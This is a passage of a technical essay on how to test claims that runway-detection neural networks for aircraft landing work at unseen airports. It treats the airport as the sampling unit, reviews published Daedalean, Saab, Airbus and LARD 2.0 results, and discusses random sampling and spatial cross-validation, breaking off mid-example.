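# Airports as the sampling unit in generalization claims for runway perception

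## What runway perception does and what a claim about unseen airports says

Runway perception is the task of finding a runway in images from a forward-looking camera on an aircraft coming in to land. Current experimental systems mostly use neural networks, programs whose millions of numerical parameters are fitted to example images in which the runway's position is already known. Developers usually want to claim that their network will also work at airports that were not in its examples. Their datasets can hold a hundred thousand images or more, but these come from only a few dozen or a few hundred airports, and images of the same airport resemble each other. Counting images can therefore make the evidence for the claim look much stronger than it is.

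Airliners can already land automatically. *LARD* (Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues, 2025), which introduced a public dataset of runway images, says the existing method is expensive to install and maintain and reduces the number of landings an airport can handle in an hour. A camera needs no equipment on the ground. It can also serve as a backup when satellite navigation or the instrument landing system (ILS, a set of radio beams that mark the path to the runway) is degraded or missing. *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* (2026) is aimed at this backup use.

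### From an image to a position

Most of these systems work in three stages. First, a detector draws a box around the runway in the full image. A second network then locates particular features in the image cropped to that box, typically the four corners of the runway. Finally, a perspective-n-point (PnP) solver computes where the camera was from the pixel positions of the corners and their surveyed coordinates on the ground. The result can then be one of several inputs to a Kalman filter, which combines noisy measurements over time, as in the system described in *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* (2026). A mistake in the first stage carries through to the others, as *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) points out, because a crop in the wrong place leaves nothing useful to measure.

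The middle stage varies most between systems. Corners slide out of the picture or disappear behind obstacles late in the approach, so *Keyline Detection with YOLO* (2026) proposes detecting the lines of the runway instead. *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021), a study by the Swiss company Daedalean for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), had already avoided relying on corners alone. Its second network outputs six numbers that describe the outline of the runway, such as the angle between its sides. A single camera cannot distinguish a wide runway far away from a narrow one nearby, so the software also looks up the runway's width in a database. When runways are parallel, nothing in the image shows which one the pilot has chosen. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based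 Landing System* (2026) handles this by painting a cue onto the image.

Only the detector and the feature network are trained. The final step can be ordinary software that applies a known formula, and it needs the coordinates or width of every runway it serves. A system may therefore have a database entry for an airport whose images were not used in its development. That airport still counts as unseen in a claim about the network. A wrong database entry is a separate fault that more training data would not fix.

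### Frames, approaches, runways, airports

A frame is one camera image, real or rendered, taken during an approach, and an approach is one descent towards one runway. Balduzzi and colleagues' camera took 6 frames a second, so an approach of about 90 seconds produced about 540 frames. If those 90 seconds cover the stretch they designed the system for, from 2 to 0.3 nautical miles before the runway, the aircraft moved about six metres between frames. The sun, the clouds and the trees beside the runway stayed where they were, so the frames are nearly the same picture at slowly changing sizes.

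Approaches are nested within runways, and runways within airports. Two approaches to one runway can differ in light and weather, but the paint, width and surrounding fields are the same. Runways at one airport share the local terrain, and often the pavement and its upkeep. Data collection also tends to be uneven across runways. In Florida, the Daedalean team flew a little over 40 approaches in three flights and collected roughly 20,000 frames by its own rounded count. Of those approaches, 25 were to a single runway.

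Computer-generated images are nested too. A generator can place the camera anywhere, so consecutive frames need not resemble each other as they do in a video, but every view of a given runway still draws on the same satellite picture or 3D model. Ducoffe and colleagues considered making thousands of images per runway but settled on a few hundred, citing "the low independence between each image" and the risk that a network would overfit to those runways. Their training set has 14,433 images of 32 runways at 16 airports.

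K is the number of distinct airports, m is the number of frames per airport, and n is the total number of frames, so n = Km when every airport has the same number of frames. The LARD training set has K = 16 and n = 14,433, so m averages about 900.

### Training data, test data and the generalization gap

Developers divide their data into three parts. They fit the network's parameters to the training data, use the validation data to compare and choose among candidate networks and settings, and finally measure the chosen network on the test data. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, a joint report by Daedalean and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), say that developers must keep the test data out of the cycle of training and validation. They allow developers to evaluate more than one network on the test data, but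 only under careful control.

Validation data need this separate treatment because choosing a model is a mild form of fitting. If a team tries thirty networks and keeps the one that does best on five particular airports, its score at those five is probably too high, even though no parameters were fitted to them. An unseen airport is therefore one that contributed no data to training, tuning or model selection, which is a stricter definition than everyday usage. Balduzzi and colleagues kept the runways in one validation set out of the training data, but those runways were not unseen in this sense because the team used validation sets to guide development. They collected no final test set because the system was still in its design phase.

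The theory behind all this compares two errors. The in-sample error, E_in, is the network's average error on the data used to develop it. The out-of-sample error, E_out, is the error to expect on a new case from the population of interest. The difference E_out − E_in is the generalization gap, and nobody can observe it directly; the usual stand-in is the difference between the test score and the training score. A generalization bound limits the gap with a stated confidence. In the form that Balduzzi and colleagues give,

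P(E_out − E_in < ε) > 1 − δ,

where ε is the tolerated gap and δ the tolerated probability that the statement is false. With more training data, ε can shrink.

Bounds of this type assume that the examples are independent and identically distributed, meaning that each comes from the same population by the same random process and that knowing one gives no extra information about the next. Consecutive frames of an approach are not independent, because each is almost entirely predictable from the one before. The sampling unit is whatever the developers drew independently from the population. The sample size in such a bound must count these units, so "more data" has to mean more of them.

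The population also needs a description. Engineers begin with the operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions under which a system is designed to work. EASA lists the ODD among the new concepts that data-driven AI brings to its guidance. The Daedalean system's conditions include daylight with the sun more than 5° above the horizon, visibility of at least 4 km, a glide path between 2.5° and 8°, and a marked, hard-surfaced runway that is in the database. *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) defines a cone of permitted positions from 6,000 to 280 metres before the start of the runway, with limits on the aircraft's pitch, roll and yaw.

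Most of these conditions concern the flight and the weather, so a developer could cover every permitted distance and angle with images from one airport, and the coverage plots would look complete. A claim about unseen airports therefore needs a target population in addition to the ODD. The target population is the set of airports the claim applies to, such as all airports in Europe with a paved runway that meets the ODD's conditions.

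### Three claims that sound alike

"The network generalizes to new data" can mean at least three things, and each has its own sampling unit.

The weakest version of the claim concerns new frames from a known approach. A developer shuffles all the frames, sets some aside and tests on those. The sampling unit is the frame, and the random draw is sound for the frames of approaches already in the dataset, but no aircraft will fly those exact approaches again. The test also does little to expose memorization, since a network that had memorized one frame would also succeed on a neighbouring frame taken a sixth of a second later. Balduzzi and colleagues kept a validation set of this sort and expected its results to be very close to those on the training data.

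A more useful claim is that the network will work on new approaches at a known airport. To test this, the developer withholds whole approaches, so the approach becomes the sampling unit. The 540 frames from one withheld descent count as one draw from the mixture of light, weather and flight paths at that airport. This claim is enough for some users, such as an operator that flies only between twenty fixed airports and has training data from each.

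To test a claim about unseen airports, the developer must withhold all data from the test airport, which makes the airport the sampling unit. A hundred more approaches there would measure the network's performance at that airport more precisely, but the sample would still be one airport. In their Florida demonstration, Balduzzi and colleagues flew to two airports that had supplied training data and to one, Vero Beach, that had supplied none. The demonstration therefore provides a sample of one for the claim about unseen airports, and Vero Beach was not a random draw, because it lies on the same stretch of coast as the other two.

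A new runway at a known airport is an intermediate case. The training data had 25 approaches to one runway at Sebastian Municipal airport and 2 to another. If the team had left out the second runway and tested on it, the markings and approach direction would have been new, but the surroundings would have been familiar. Withholding a runway does not guarantee that its airport is unseen, so Bougacha and colleagues split their data by airport to rule out this kind of leak.

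Generalizing from synthetic to real images is a separate problem from generalizing to new airports. Ducoffe and colleagues set one task in which a network trained on synthetic images must find new runways in synthetic images, and another in which it must find the training runways in real footage. A network could pass both and still fail on real footage of a new airport, since neither task combines the two changes.

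Runways differ between airports in surface, width and surrounding terrain, and a network can pick up on any of these. International practice standardizes runway markings, so a network that relied on the markings alone might do about equally well everywhere, and frames from different airports would be nearly interchangeable. Only measurements at separate airports can show how much a network relies on the features that vary.

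### Three invented airports

Suppose a developer tests a network at three airports that are unseen in the strict sense, with two approaches to each airport and 540 frames per approach. The test set then has K = 3 airports, m = 1,080 frames per airport and n = 3,240 frames in total. A frame fails if the network misses the runway or places any corner too far from its true position. The airport failure rate, p_a, is the share of frames at airport a that fail.

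| Airport | Frames | Failed frames | p_a |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,080 | 27 | 2.5% |
| B | 1,080 | 54 | 5% |
| C | 1,080 | 324 | 30% |

The failure rate over all 3,240 frames is 12.5%, which doesn't match the rate at any of the three airports. It is much too high for A and much too low for C.

The table also depends on choices the developer must make beforehand. One is how to count outputs that the system rejects. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) adds a check that discards faulty estimates during flight. A discarded estimate is less dangerous than an undetected wrong one, but it still leaves the pilot without guidance. Another choice is whether to count frames or approaches. All 324 failures at C might come from a single descent into low sun, in which case 60% of the frames in that approach failed and none in the other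 did. If an approach counts as failed when more than a fifth of its frames fail, the failure rate at C would then be 50%. With only two approaches, the developer could not yet tell whether the failures were due to the airport or the time of day.

For a claim about many airports, it helps to classify each one as passing or failing. A failing airport is one whose failure rate exceeds a threshold fixed in advance. With a threshold of 10%, C fails and the others pass. The threshold is fixed in advance because a developer who had already seen the table could choose 35% and report no failing airports.

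One failure among three airports suggests, very loosely, that π, the share of failing airports in the target population, is about a third. If the developer drew the three airports at random and judged each one correctly, exactly one failure would turn up about 14% of the time when π is 5%, and about 19% of the time when π is 70%. The result therefore barely distinguishes a network that fails at one airport in twenty from one that fails at most of them. Ten more approaches to each airport would raise n from 3,240 to 19,440 and make the three verdicts more reliable, but K would still be 3 and the two percentages would not change.

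## Evidence that performance depends on the airport

Testing whether the airport matters requires measuring the same network at airports that supplied its training data and at airports that did not. Published measurements of this kind seem to be scarce. The most detailed come from a study that Balduzzi and colleagues carried out with the FAA from September 2020 to September 2021. The FAA put their report on its website in May 2022, according to a press release that AVweb (2022) carried. The study is now old, and a current network might well do better than the one they tested, an ensemble of four small networks with about 2.25 million parameters each.

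### Familiar and excluded runways in the Daedalean study

The team collected over 200,000 real images at 14 airports in Europe and the United States. Trained annotators marked the runway in each image by hand. The team also added about 30,000 synthetic images and used roughly 85% of the images for training.

The validation sets, of about 2,000 images each, differ in how closely they resemble the training data. One is a random selection of real frames. Three more consist of whole approaches to runways at Buochs in Switzerland, Brno in the Czech Republic and Valkaria in Florida. These approaches were withheld from training, but the network had trained on other approaches to the same runways. The last set contains approaches to runways that supplied no training images.

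Two of the network's six outputs are the horizontal and vertical coordinates of the vanishing point, where the two sides of the runway would meet if extended. The network also predicts a standard deviation for each output as a measure of uncertainty. If the errors follow a normal distribution and the predicted standard deviations are correct, about 68% of errors should fall within one standard deviation. A higher share means the predicted standard deviations are too large, and a lower share means they are too small.

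| Validation set | Horizontal error in pixels, median / 95th percentile | Vertical error in pixels, median / 95th percentile | Errors within stated uncertainty, horizontal / vertical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random frames | 0.6 / 6.4 | 1.6 / 16.8 | 88% / 73% |
| Withheld approaches, Buochs | 0.5 / 23.0 | 1.0 / 15.9 | 84% / 81% |
| Withheld approaches, Valkaria | 1.0 / 11.5 | 1.3 / 6.4 | 70% / 54% |
| Withheld approaches, Brno | 0.6 / 5.5 | 6.2 / 52.8 | 89% / 23% |
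| Excluded runways | 2.9 / 130.2 | 16.8 / 292.4 | 49% / 23% |

Balduzzi and colleagues label the first row "Training (real)", but the network did not train on those frames. From that row to the last, the median horizontal error grows about fivefold and the 95th percentile about twentyfold. Error on an excluded runway therefore rose moderately for a typical frame and far more for the worst frames.

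The network also became overconfident on excluded runways. For four of the six outputs, fewer than half the errors fell within the predicted uncertainty. The system's Kalman filter gives more weight to measurements with a small predicted uncertainty, so it would give overconfident measurements too much weight. One of the system's checks for unfamiliar images uses the same uncertainty, so it could also miss images where the network is confidently wrong.

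Random frames are an easy baseline, however, because part of the gap between the first row and the last comes from flying a new approach and would also appear at a familiar runway. That part can be large. The network had seen the runway at Brno, yet its median vertical error there was about four times the figure for random frames, and its vertical uncertainty was as inaccurate as on the excluded runways. The team also found slight systematic errors at Buochs and attributed them to the particular approach pattern flown there.

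It is fairer to compare the excluded runways with the worst of the three sets of withheld approaches. The excluded runways' median errors for the vanishing point are still almost three times as large, and their 95th percentile errors are between five and six times as large. The excluded runways also have the largest errors on all four other outputs. This gap is much smaller than the one between random frames and excluded runways.

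The team's explanation was that the network had memorized some aspects of the training runways. They suggested collecting images of more runways, simplifying the network, or randomly altering the training images more aggressively, for example in rotation and contrast. They considered generalization good on runways the network had seen, but wrote that unseen runways needed further development.

Another of their tests hints at what the network may have learned. They blurred one small square of the image at a time and recorded how much the aircraft's estimated position changed. On approaches to Brno, Buochs and Valkaria, it changed most when the blur fell on the runway or the horizon, as one would hope. At Buochs, however, the surroundings, which differ from airport to airport, became more important as the aircraft got closer. All three were training runways, so the test did not measure what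 the network relies on at an unfamiliar one.

### What the Daedalean figures leave out

Balduzzi and colleagues do not say in their dataset description how many runways they excluded, or whether those runways were at airports that supplied other training data. The row could describe one runway or several. At 540 frames per approach, 2,000 images would make up fewer than four complete approaches, although the team may have taken fewer frames from each of more approaches.

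The figures are also an example from partway through development, after 275 of a possible 1,000 training rounds. The team had no test set and assessed the network on the validation sets that had guided its development, so the true gap could be somewhat larger than the one in the table.

A later chapter of the same report contains a further piece of evidence, in the calculation of a generalization bound. The team worked with normalized errors, meaning each error divided by its stated uncertainty, and bounded the gap between the average on the test data and the true average by

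ε = √2 · σ · erf⁻¹(1 − δ) / √n,

where σ is the standard deviation of the normalized errors, δ is the tolerated probability of being wrong, n is the number of test frames, and erf⁻¹ is the inverse of the error function, which comes from the normal distribution. They assumed σ below 5, set δ just under 10⁻⁸ and imagined a test set of a million frames with the same errors as their validation data. The result is an ε of about 0.03, which is very tight.

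Before the calculation, they removed one runway from the data because its errors were biased enough to distort the analysis that followed. They think the bias most likely came from a lack of training data. They do not name the runway in that passage.

That one deletion is hard to reconcile with their description of the data as measuring generalization to arbitrary runways. The formula for ε depends on the number of frames but not on where they came from, so a million frames of one runway give the same ε as a thousand frames of each of a thousand runways. An aircraft landing at the deleted runway would encounter errors that the bound does not cover.

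The Florida demonstration flights add a few observations from a truly unseen airport, Vero Beach. On the first flight, the aircraft made four approaches to one runway, and the system gave good guidance on two of them. On the other two, a parallel runway came into view first and the system never locked on to the intended one. It detected the problem from its high uncertainty and gave no guidance, which is the safer way to fail. On the second flight, it performed well on all three approaches to the parallel runway, despite glare from a low sun.

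That makes two failures in seven approaches, both caused by the airport's layout. The summary with the press release on AVweb mentions successful identification of both trained and untrained runways, which is accurate but incomplete.

### Changing one thing at a time in simulation

Real flights to different airports also differ in weather, light and flight path, so the Daedalean team could not isolate the effect of the runway. A simulator can change the runway and hold everything else fixed. Lindén, Tagebrand and colleagues did this at the Swedish aerospace company Saab and at Mälardalen University for *Curating Datasets for Visual Runway Detection* (2021).

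The researchers trained two runway detectors, each on 8,000 images of simulated approaches to Lisbon. Both training sets used positions that real airliners had broadcast while landing there in January 2021, but in one set the researchers shifted each position by a small random amount. Every training image showed a cloudless sky at two in the afternoon, with the aircraft level and pointing along the runway.

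The researchers then built test sets that each changed one of these conditions. They varied the time of day between 06:30 and 19:00, the roll by up to ±7°, the pitch from 0° to 10°, the heading by up to ±20°, and the cloud over the simulator's range from 0 to 5. For the last two sets, they moved the approaches to Hamad International in Doha and Paris Orly, respectively.

They measured average precision (AP), a score from 0 to 100 that rises as a detector finds more runways and raises fewer false alarms. They averaged it over ten thresholds for how closely the predicted box must overlap the true one.

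Changing the airport lowered the score far more than any other change. Lindén and colleagues describe a dramatic drop at Orly and a worse one at Doha, where the score fell to a fraction of the Lisbon figure, though they show the exact scores only in a bar chart. The aircraft's attitude mattered more close to the runway, while cloud and time of day mattered more at a distance. The researchers thought the simulated Orly looked more like Lisbon than Doha did, which is consistent with the smaller drop at Orly. They concluded that the airport was the most important thing to vary in a training set.

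That ranking depends on which other conditions the researchers included and how far they varied each one. They left out fog and night, and discarded rain because the simulator drew it incorrectly. A foggy night might have lowered performance as much as Doha did. The simulator's scenery could also be more detailed at one airport than at another, and that difference would look like an effect of the airport itself.

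More importantly, these detectors were trained at only one airport (K = 1), so they could not learn which features runways share and which are peculiar to Lisbon. We would therefore expect a severe drop in performance at other airports, and we can infer little from its size about a detector trained at fifty airports.

The Saab team also had real footage, but only ten videos of landings at a single airport, Stockholm Skavsta. They trained on seven videos at a time, used two for validation and tested on one, rotating through all ten. A detector trained only on real images averaged an AP of 78.5, and one first trained on synthetic images averaged 79.5, a difference that was not statistically significant.

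Both scores come from new approaches to an airport already in the training data. The researchers expected synthetic training to help more on a runway absent from the real training footage, and they noted that such a test would be more realistic. They withheld whole cities for one of the car datasets in the same paper, but they could not withhold an airport because their footage came from only one.

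### Newer studies with more airports

Recent work has moved towards more airports with fewer images from each. In *Keyline Detection with YOLO*, Airbus researchers trained on 6,730 real images from 95 airports, about 71 per airport, whereas the Daedalean team had averaged more than 14,000. The Airbus test set holds 683 images from 38 approaches to ten other airports, and the validation set covers another ten. No airport appears in more than one of the three sets, so the test airports are unseen in the strict sense.

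On those ten airports, the best version of their smaller model reached an average precision of 55.7 for the lines of the runway, with a standard deviation of 0.8 across three training runs of the same network from different random starting points. The team tested all three trained networks on the same ten airports, so the standard deviation does not measure how much the score would change with ten others.

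The paper gives only pooled scores, which can hide differences between airports. A version that predicts both corners and lines found at least three accurately placed features, the minimum for calculating the camera's position, in 99.3% of the test images. The remaining 0.7% is about five images. These failures would be little cause for concern if they were spread across the ten airports, but if all five came from one airport with 68 images, its failure rate would be about 7% and the pooled score would be the same.

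There is also no matching score for new approaches at the 95 training airports, so the Airbus result shows that the network works to some degree at unseen airports, but not how much its performance drops there. The result also cannot be compared with the Daedalean figures, because average precision and pixel errors measure different things.

The other papers found from 2025 and 2026 mostly compared something else. Bougacha and colleagues trained detectors on images from every source but one to see how simulator variety affects generalization, which tests performance on new image sources rather than new airports. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) split the data for its landing case study randomly by runway, so the test airports were not necessarily unseen.

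Airbus probably has the data for a direct comparison. Its Silicon Valley unit, Acubed, announced that it had collected images and other data at over 100 US airports. The campaign began in California in 2019 (AIN, 2024) and moved to the eastern states in 2023. A Beechcraft Baron 58 fitted with cameras and sensors visited the airports over four months in a range of weather and light. The team wanted airports that large commercial aircraft use and planned several approaches at each, with different sun angles, according to Acubed's *Multiple Approach Flight Imagery & Data to Automate Commercial Aircraft Landings*.

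With a hundred airports, a developer could withhold thirty, score each one separately, and compare the results with new approaches at the other seventy. Acubed does not appear to have published anything like this. In *Wayfinding, Day or Night*, an undated post on the company's website, Tieu and Tawari wrote that the team was still developing ways to measure generalization to unseen data.

It is not yet clear whether the gap has narrowed since 2021. It may have, because training on 95 airports ought to help, and the Daedalean and Saab teams both recommended this approach in their own terms. But showing that the gap has narrowed requires a score for each side of the comparison, and the newer papers report at most one.

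### What two or three new airports can show

A low score at one new airport is enough to refute the claim that a network performs equally well everywhere, provided the score is based on enough approaches that unlucky weather is not a plausible explanation. The Saab detectors' results at Doha refuted this claim in simulation, where the researchers controlled the weather.

It is harder to show that the drop came from the lack of training data at the new airport. Doha and Orly might just be difficult airports. If airports differed only in difficulty, and training at an airport gave no advantage there, Lisbon would still have come out best of the three about one time in three. It is hard to believe that a detector trained at Doha would also do badly there, but this judgment is based on general experience with neural networks, since Lindén and colleagues did not test it.

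A simulator study could easily determine whether airport difficulty alone explains the difference in performance by training one detector at Lisbon and another at Doha, then testing both at both airports. If each detector does better at the airport where it was trained, difficulty alone cannot be the reason. The Daedalean comparison also doesn't rule out difficulty, because the excluded runways may have been harder than the others.

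Under either explanation, a good score at Lisbon does not predict the network's score at Doha. Anyone who wants to use the network elsewhere also needs to know how much scores vary from one new airport to another, and testing at two or three airports gives very little information about that.

Let s be the standard deviation of the scores observed at K new airports, and τ the true standard deviation across the target population. If the developer draws the airports at random and their scores follow a normal distribution, a 95% confidence interval for τ runs from

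s · √((K − 1)/χ²₀.₉₇₅) to s · √((K − 1)/χ²₀.₀₂₅),

where the two χ² values are the 97.5th and 2.5th percentiles of the chi-squared distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom. The interval depends on K alone, apart from the factor s.

| New airports (K) | 95% interval for τ |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.45s to 32s |
| 3 | 0.52s to 6.3s |
| 10 | 0.69s to 1.8s |
| 30 | 0.80s to 1.3s |

If a detector had average precisions of 40, 50 and 60 at three hypothetical airports, the observed standard deviation would be 10, and the interval for the true standard deviation would run from about 5 to 63. A standard deviation on a scale from 0 to 100 cannot exceed 50, so the upper limit of the interval rules out no possible value.

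A simpler way to see the problem does not require a normal distribution. If a developer draws four airports at random and tests three of them, each of the four is equally likely to be the one where the system performs worst (leaving ties aside), so the system has a one in four chance of performing worse at the untested airport than at any of the other three. After ten tested airports, the chance that it performs worse at the next one than at all ten is one in eleven.

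The Airbus test set has ten airports, so scoring each one separately would already give a rough idea of the spread. But with only about four approaches to each airport, some of the differences between scores would come from the light and weather on the day, so the raw spread would exaggerate how much the airports themselves differ.

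## Choosing the airports and deciding what counts as a separate one

The one-in-eleven chance and the intervals for τ hold only if the developer drew the airports at random. None of the teams discussed so far reports doing that. They mostly used airports they could fly to or get good images of, and such a sample can be unrepresentative even if it is large.

### From a target population to a list

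A developer needs a list of airports to sample from at random, so the target population must be defined precisely enough to produce that list. For example, "European airports with a paved runway" leaves open whether military airfields and private airstrips count, and whether a runway with worn-out markings qualifies.

Free databases are a reasonable starting point. Bougacha and colleagues began with OurAirports, which lists airports worldwide and their runway coordinates. The runway corners were usually wrong by a few metres and sometimes by more. The team had to correct these errors because they ruin image labels, but they don't affect a random draw of airports. Missing airports, closed airports and duplicates are more of a problem. EuroAirport, near Basel, has three airline codes for a single airfield, so a list with a row for each code would make it three times as likely to be drawn. Ducoffe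 and colleagues mention several other open databases, including GeoNames, that a developer could use to look for missing airports.

The developer then removes airports outside the ODD, and should finish this before drawing the sample. The claim doesn't cover airports removed at this stage. If the developer draws an airport and then drops it because the owner refuses permission or the satellite picture is bad, the claim still covers that airport, but its result is missing. Substituting a more convenient airport nearby hides the missing result without supplying it.

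### Ways of drawing the airports

In a probability sample, every member of the population has some chance of selection, and the researcher knows that chance for the members selected. Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021) explain in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy* that these two conditions let researchers prove that an estimate is unbiased, meaning correct on average over repeated draws, and compute a valid confidence interval.

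A simple random draw gives every set of K airports the same chance of selection. In a stratified draw, the developer divides the list of airports into groups, such as large and small airports, and draws at random within each. In a traffic-weighted draw, an airport's chance of selection is proportional to its number of landings. A convenience sample is whichever airports are easy to use, so the chances of selection are unknown and often zero.

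Suppose a target population has 200 large airports and 800 small ones. A network fails at 4 of the large airports (2%) and 160 of the small ones (20%), so π is 16.4%. The large airports handle 95% of the landings, and airports within each group have equal traffic. The developer knows none of the failure figures and can test at most 60 airports.

| Draw | Large / small airports expected | Failing airports expected in the sample |
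|---|---|---|
| Simple random | 12 / 48 | 16.4% |
| Stratified, 30 from each group | 30 / 30 | 11% |
| Traffic-weighted | 57 / 3 | 2.9% |
| Convenience, large airports near the developer | 60 / 0 | Unknown |

The simple random sample estimates π directly. The stratified sample needs a correction, because small airports make up 80% of the population but only half of the sample. Weighting the small airports' rate by 0.8 and the other group's rate by 0.2 brings the expected figure back to 16.4%, and the developer also gets a usable estimate for each group.

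The traffic-weighted figure of 2.9% instead measures the share of landings that take place at failing airports. A regulator concerned with the total number of accidents might prefer it, but the owner of a small airfield probably would not. The developer could convert it into an estimate of π by weighting each airport in inverse proportion to its chance of selection, but this would increase the variance. Each of the three small airports would then represent about 267 others, so a single failure among them would change the estimate enormously.

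The convenience sample cannot be corrected this way because the small airports had no chance of being selected. Its results are still valid for the 60 airports in it.

Choosing airports for variety does not solve this problem either, because hand-picked test airports have no known probability of selection. Ducoffe and colleagues wanted a mix of surfaces, markings and terrain from around the world, which probably helps a network learn. Their 103 labelled real images come from 36 airports, each included because someone had filmed a landing there and gave permission to use the video. Developers can choose training airports however they like without biasing an estimate of π, as long as they draw the test airports at random from the rest.

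### Which airports LARD 2.0 represents

LARD 2.0 has more airports than any other dataset described so far. Bougacha and colleagues began with the world's 300 busiest airports and discarded those with badly pixelated or otherwise unusable satellite images, which left 260. For each of about 980 runways, they chose 30 random camera poses (positions and orientations), ten in each of three distance bands. They rendered every pose with Google Earth, Bing Maps, ArcGIS and the flight simulators X-Plane and Flight Simulator.

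That plan called for about 29,400 images per source, or 147,000 in all. About 110,000 passed the quality checks. In slides for a 2025 conference, Bougacha and colleagues give a total of 115,259, with 26,959 from Flight Simulator and 18,125 from Bing Maps. Bing Maps therefore lost more than a third of its planned images, and Flight Simulator lost less than a tenth.

The 260 airports come from the top of a ranking rather than a random draw. This hardly matters for a claim about the 300 busiest airports, because the dataset includes nearly all of them, but the 40 discarded airports still leave some uncertainty. Suppose a developer tested a network trained elsewhere at all 260 airports and it failed at 13 of them, or 5%. The failure rate across all 300 would be 4.3% if the network worked at every discarded airport and 17.7% if it failed at every one.

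The true figure would probably be nearer the lower end. A blurred satellite picture does not make the real runway harder to see from an aircraft. But image quality could be worse in remote or mountainous regions, in which case the discarded airports would differ from those kept in ways that matter. The later quality checks may have had a similar effect, since the team also removed images whose camera position was inside a hillside.

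The dataset offers very little support for claims about small airfields, because the traffic ranking excludes nearly all of them. Bougacha and colleagues also required each runway to have a "piano", the row of painted stripes at its start, which removed some of the smaller runways at the large airports. Small airfields often have narrower runways, with fainter paint or none, and trees or houses close by, so a network trained and tested only at major airports might fail there.

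The detector might also do better at small airfields, since they usually have simple layouts and a parallel runway caused both of the Daedalean system's failures at Vero Beach. Without tests at small airfields, whether it would do better or worse is a guess. The conference slides show a detector trained on all of LARD 2.0 running on a video from an airport outside the list, but that airport is Lanzarote, which airliners use, and the weather was sunny.

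### Deciding what counts as one airport

The simplest rule is that each row of the cleaned list is one airport, and everything recorded or rendered there belongs to it. For LARD 2.0, this rule gives a much smaller number than the other ways of counting.

| What one counts | Number in LARD 2.0 |
|---|---|
| Images | About 110,000 |
| Planned camera poses | About 29,400 |
| Runways, by landing direction | About 980 |
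| Strips of pavement | About 490 |
| Airports | 260 |

The figure of 490 is inferred from how Bougacha and colleagues name their runways. Their example for Toulouse lists 14L, 14R, 32L and 32R. The numbers are compass headings in tens of degrees, so 14R and 32L are the same strip of pavement approached from opposite ends. The two approaches have different views beyond the runway but share its width, surface and upkeep.

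Parallel runways count as one airport even though they can have different widths and markings, partly because a camera approaching one often captures the other. A developer who trained on 14L and tested on 14R could be testing on a runway already visible in the training images.

Two airports that serve one city, such as Paris Orly and Charles de Gaulle, count as separate. Each has its own layout and pavement, and a network could easily fail at one and work at the other. However, they share a climate and a national authority, and these similarities need to be handled separately.

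One airport rendered by five sources counts as one. Let y_as be the network's score at airport a in images from source s, and write it as

y_as = μ + A_a + S_s + e_as,

where μ is the overall average, A_a is the effect of the airport, S_s is the effect of the image source, and e_as is whatever is peculiar to that combination. Averaging over five sources makes e_as matter less, but A_a is the same in all five and remains in full. LARD 2.0 has up to 1,300 combinations of airport and source, and they contain only 260 values of A_a. If a network confuses two parallel runways because of the airport's layout, it will probably do so in every rendering, especially since Bougacha and colleagues used the same camera poses for all five.

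The extra renderings are useful for learning about S_s. In the LARD 2.0 experiments, a detector trained only on X-Plane images did well on X-Plane images of the test airports and poorly on images from every other source. A developer with only X-Plane could therefore test at a hundred unseen airports, get good results and still be badly wrong about the detector's performance at real ones. Detectors trained on ArcGIS and Bing Maps worked reasonably well on each other's images, probably because both sources drape flat satellite pictures over the terrain. The five sources therefore provide fewer than five separate tests of how well a network performs on a new source.

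A generator that invented entire airports would supply new layouts, but these would not raise K for a claim about real airports, because they would be a sample of what the generator can produce.

### Airports that resemble each other

Counting each airport as a separate sample may still overstate the amount of independent evidence. Airports under the same national authority can have similar runway painting and maintenance, neighbouring airports share terrain, and one supplier's imagery can cover an entire region. If such airports tend to pass or fail together, 50 of them provide less information than 50 unrelated ones.

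Ecologists have argued about a similar problem for years. In *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*, Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020) used satellite, climate and terrain data to predict the mass of living trees in each square kilometre of central African forest. They had measurements from over 190,000 plots and tested their model by cross-validation, holding back each part of the data in turn and training on the rest. When they split the data randomly, the model explained 53% of the variation. When they held back one of 44 geographical clusters at a time, it explained 14%, and its typical error was only about 5% smaller than if they had guessed the average everywhere.

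A second model that used only map coordinates performed about equally well. The satellite and environmental data were also distinctive enough to identify a location to within about 25 km. The first model was apparently locating each point and reproducing the values measured nearby. A runway network that recognizes an airport by its surroundings would have the same weakness.

In *Cross-validation strategies for data with temporal, spatial, hierarchical, or phylogenetic structure*, Roberts, Bahn and colleagues (2017) recommended holding back whole blocks of related data, such as regions, periods or groups like the members of one hyena clan. They also warned that holding back a block can remove an entire range of conditions from the training data, which makes the test harder than the real task.

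Wadoux and colleagues took this warning further and argued against spatial blocks. They treated an existing map of forest biomass in part of the Amazon as the truth, so they could calculate a model's real error, and repeatedly drew 500 training points from it. Holding back spatial blocks overestimated the error, whether the training points were scattered or clustered. Random splits gave nearly the right error for scattered points but underestimated it for clustered ones. A fresh random sample of test points gave the right error on average in every case.

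Some researchers argue that a probability sample makes spatial cross-validation unnecessary, because random selection makes the test points independent. Nearby places may have similar errors, but if each test point is picked without regard to the others, the estimate is unbiased no matter how close the points happen to fall to the training data.

Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026), in *Moving Beyond Spatial and Random Cross-Validation in Environmental Modelling*, accept that only a probability sample guarantees an unbiased estimate. For the many researchers who cannot get one, they recommend splits in which the test points are about as far from the training points as the places where the model will be used.

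By that standard, withholding whole airports is right for a claim about unseen airports, but withholding whole countries would be too strict a test if most of those airports are in countries that supplied training data. A developer who can draw at random should draw the test airports from the listed airports that were not used in development. Some test airports will be close to a training airport, but so will some of the airports in the population.

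How far resemblance reduces the count depends on the draw. Imagine ten countries with 100 airports each, and a network that fails at every airport in one country because of its unusual markings and works everywhere else. The true π is 10%. Three developers each test 50 airports:

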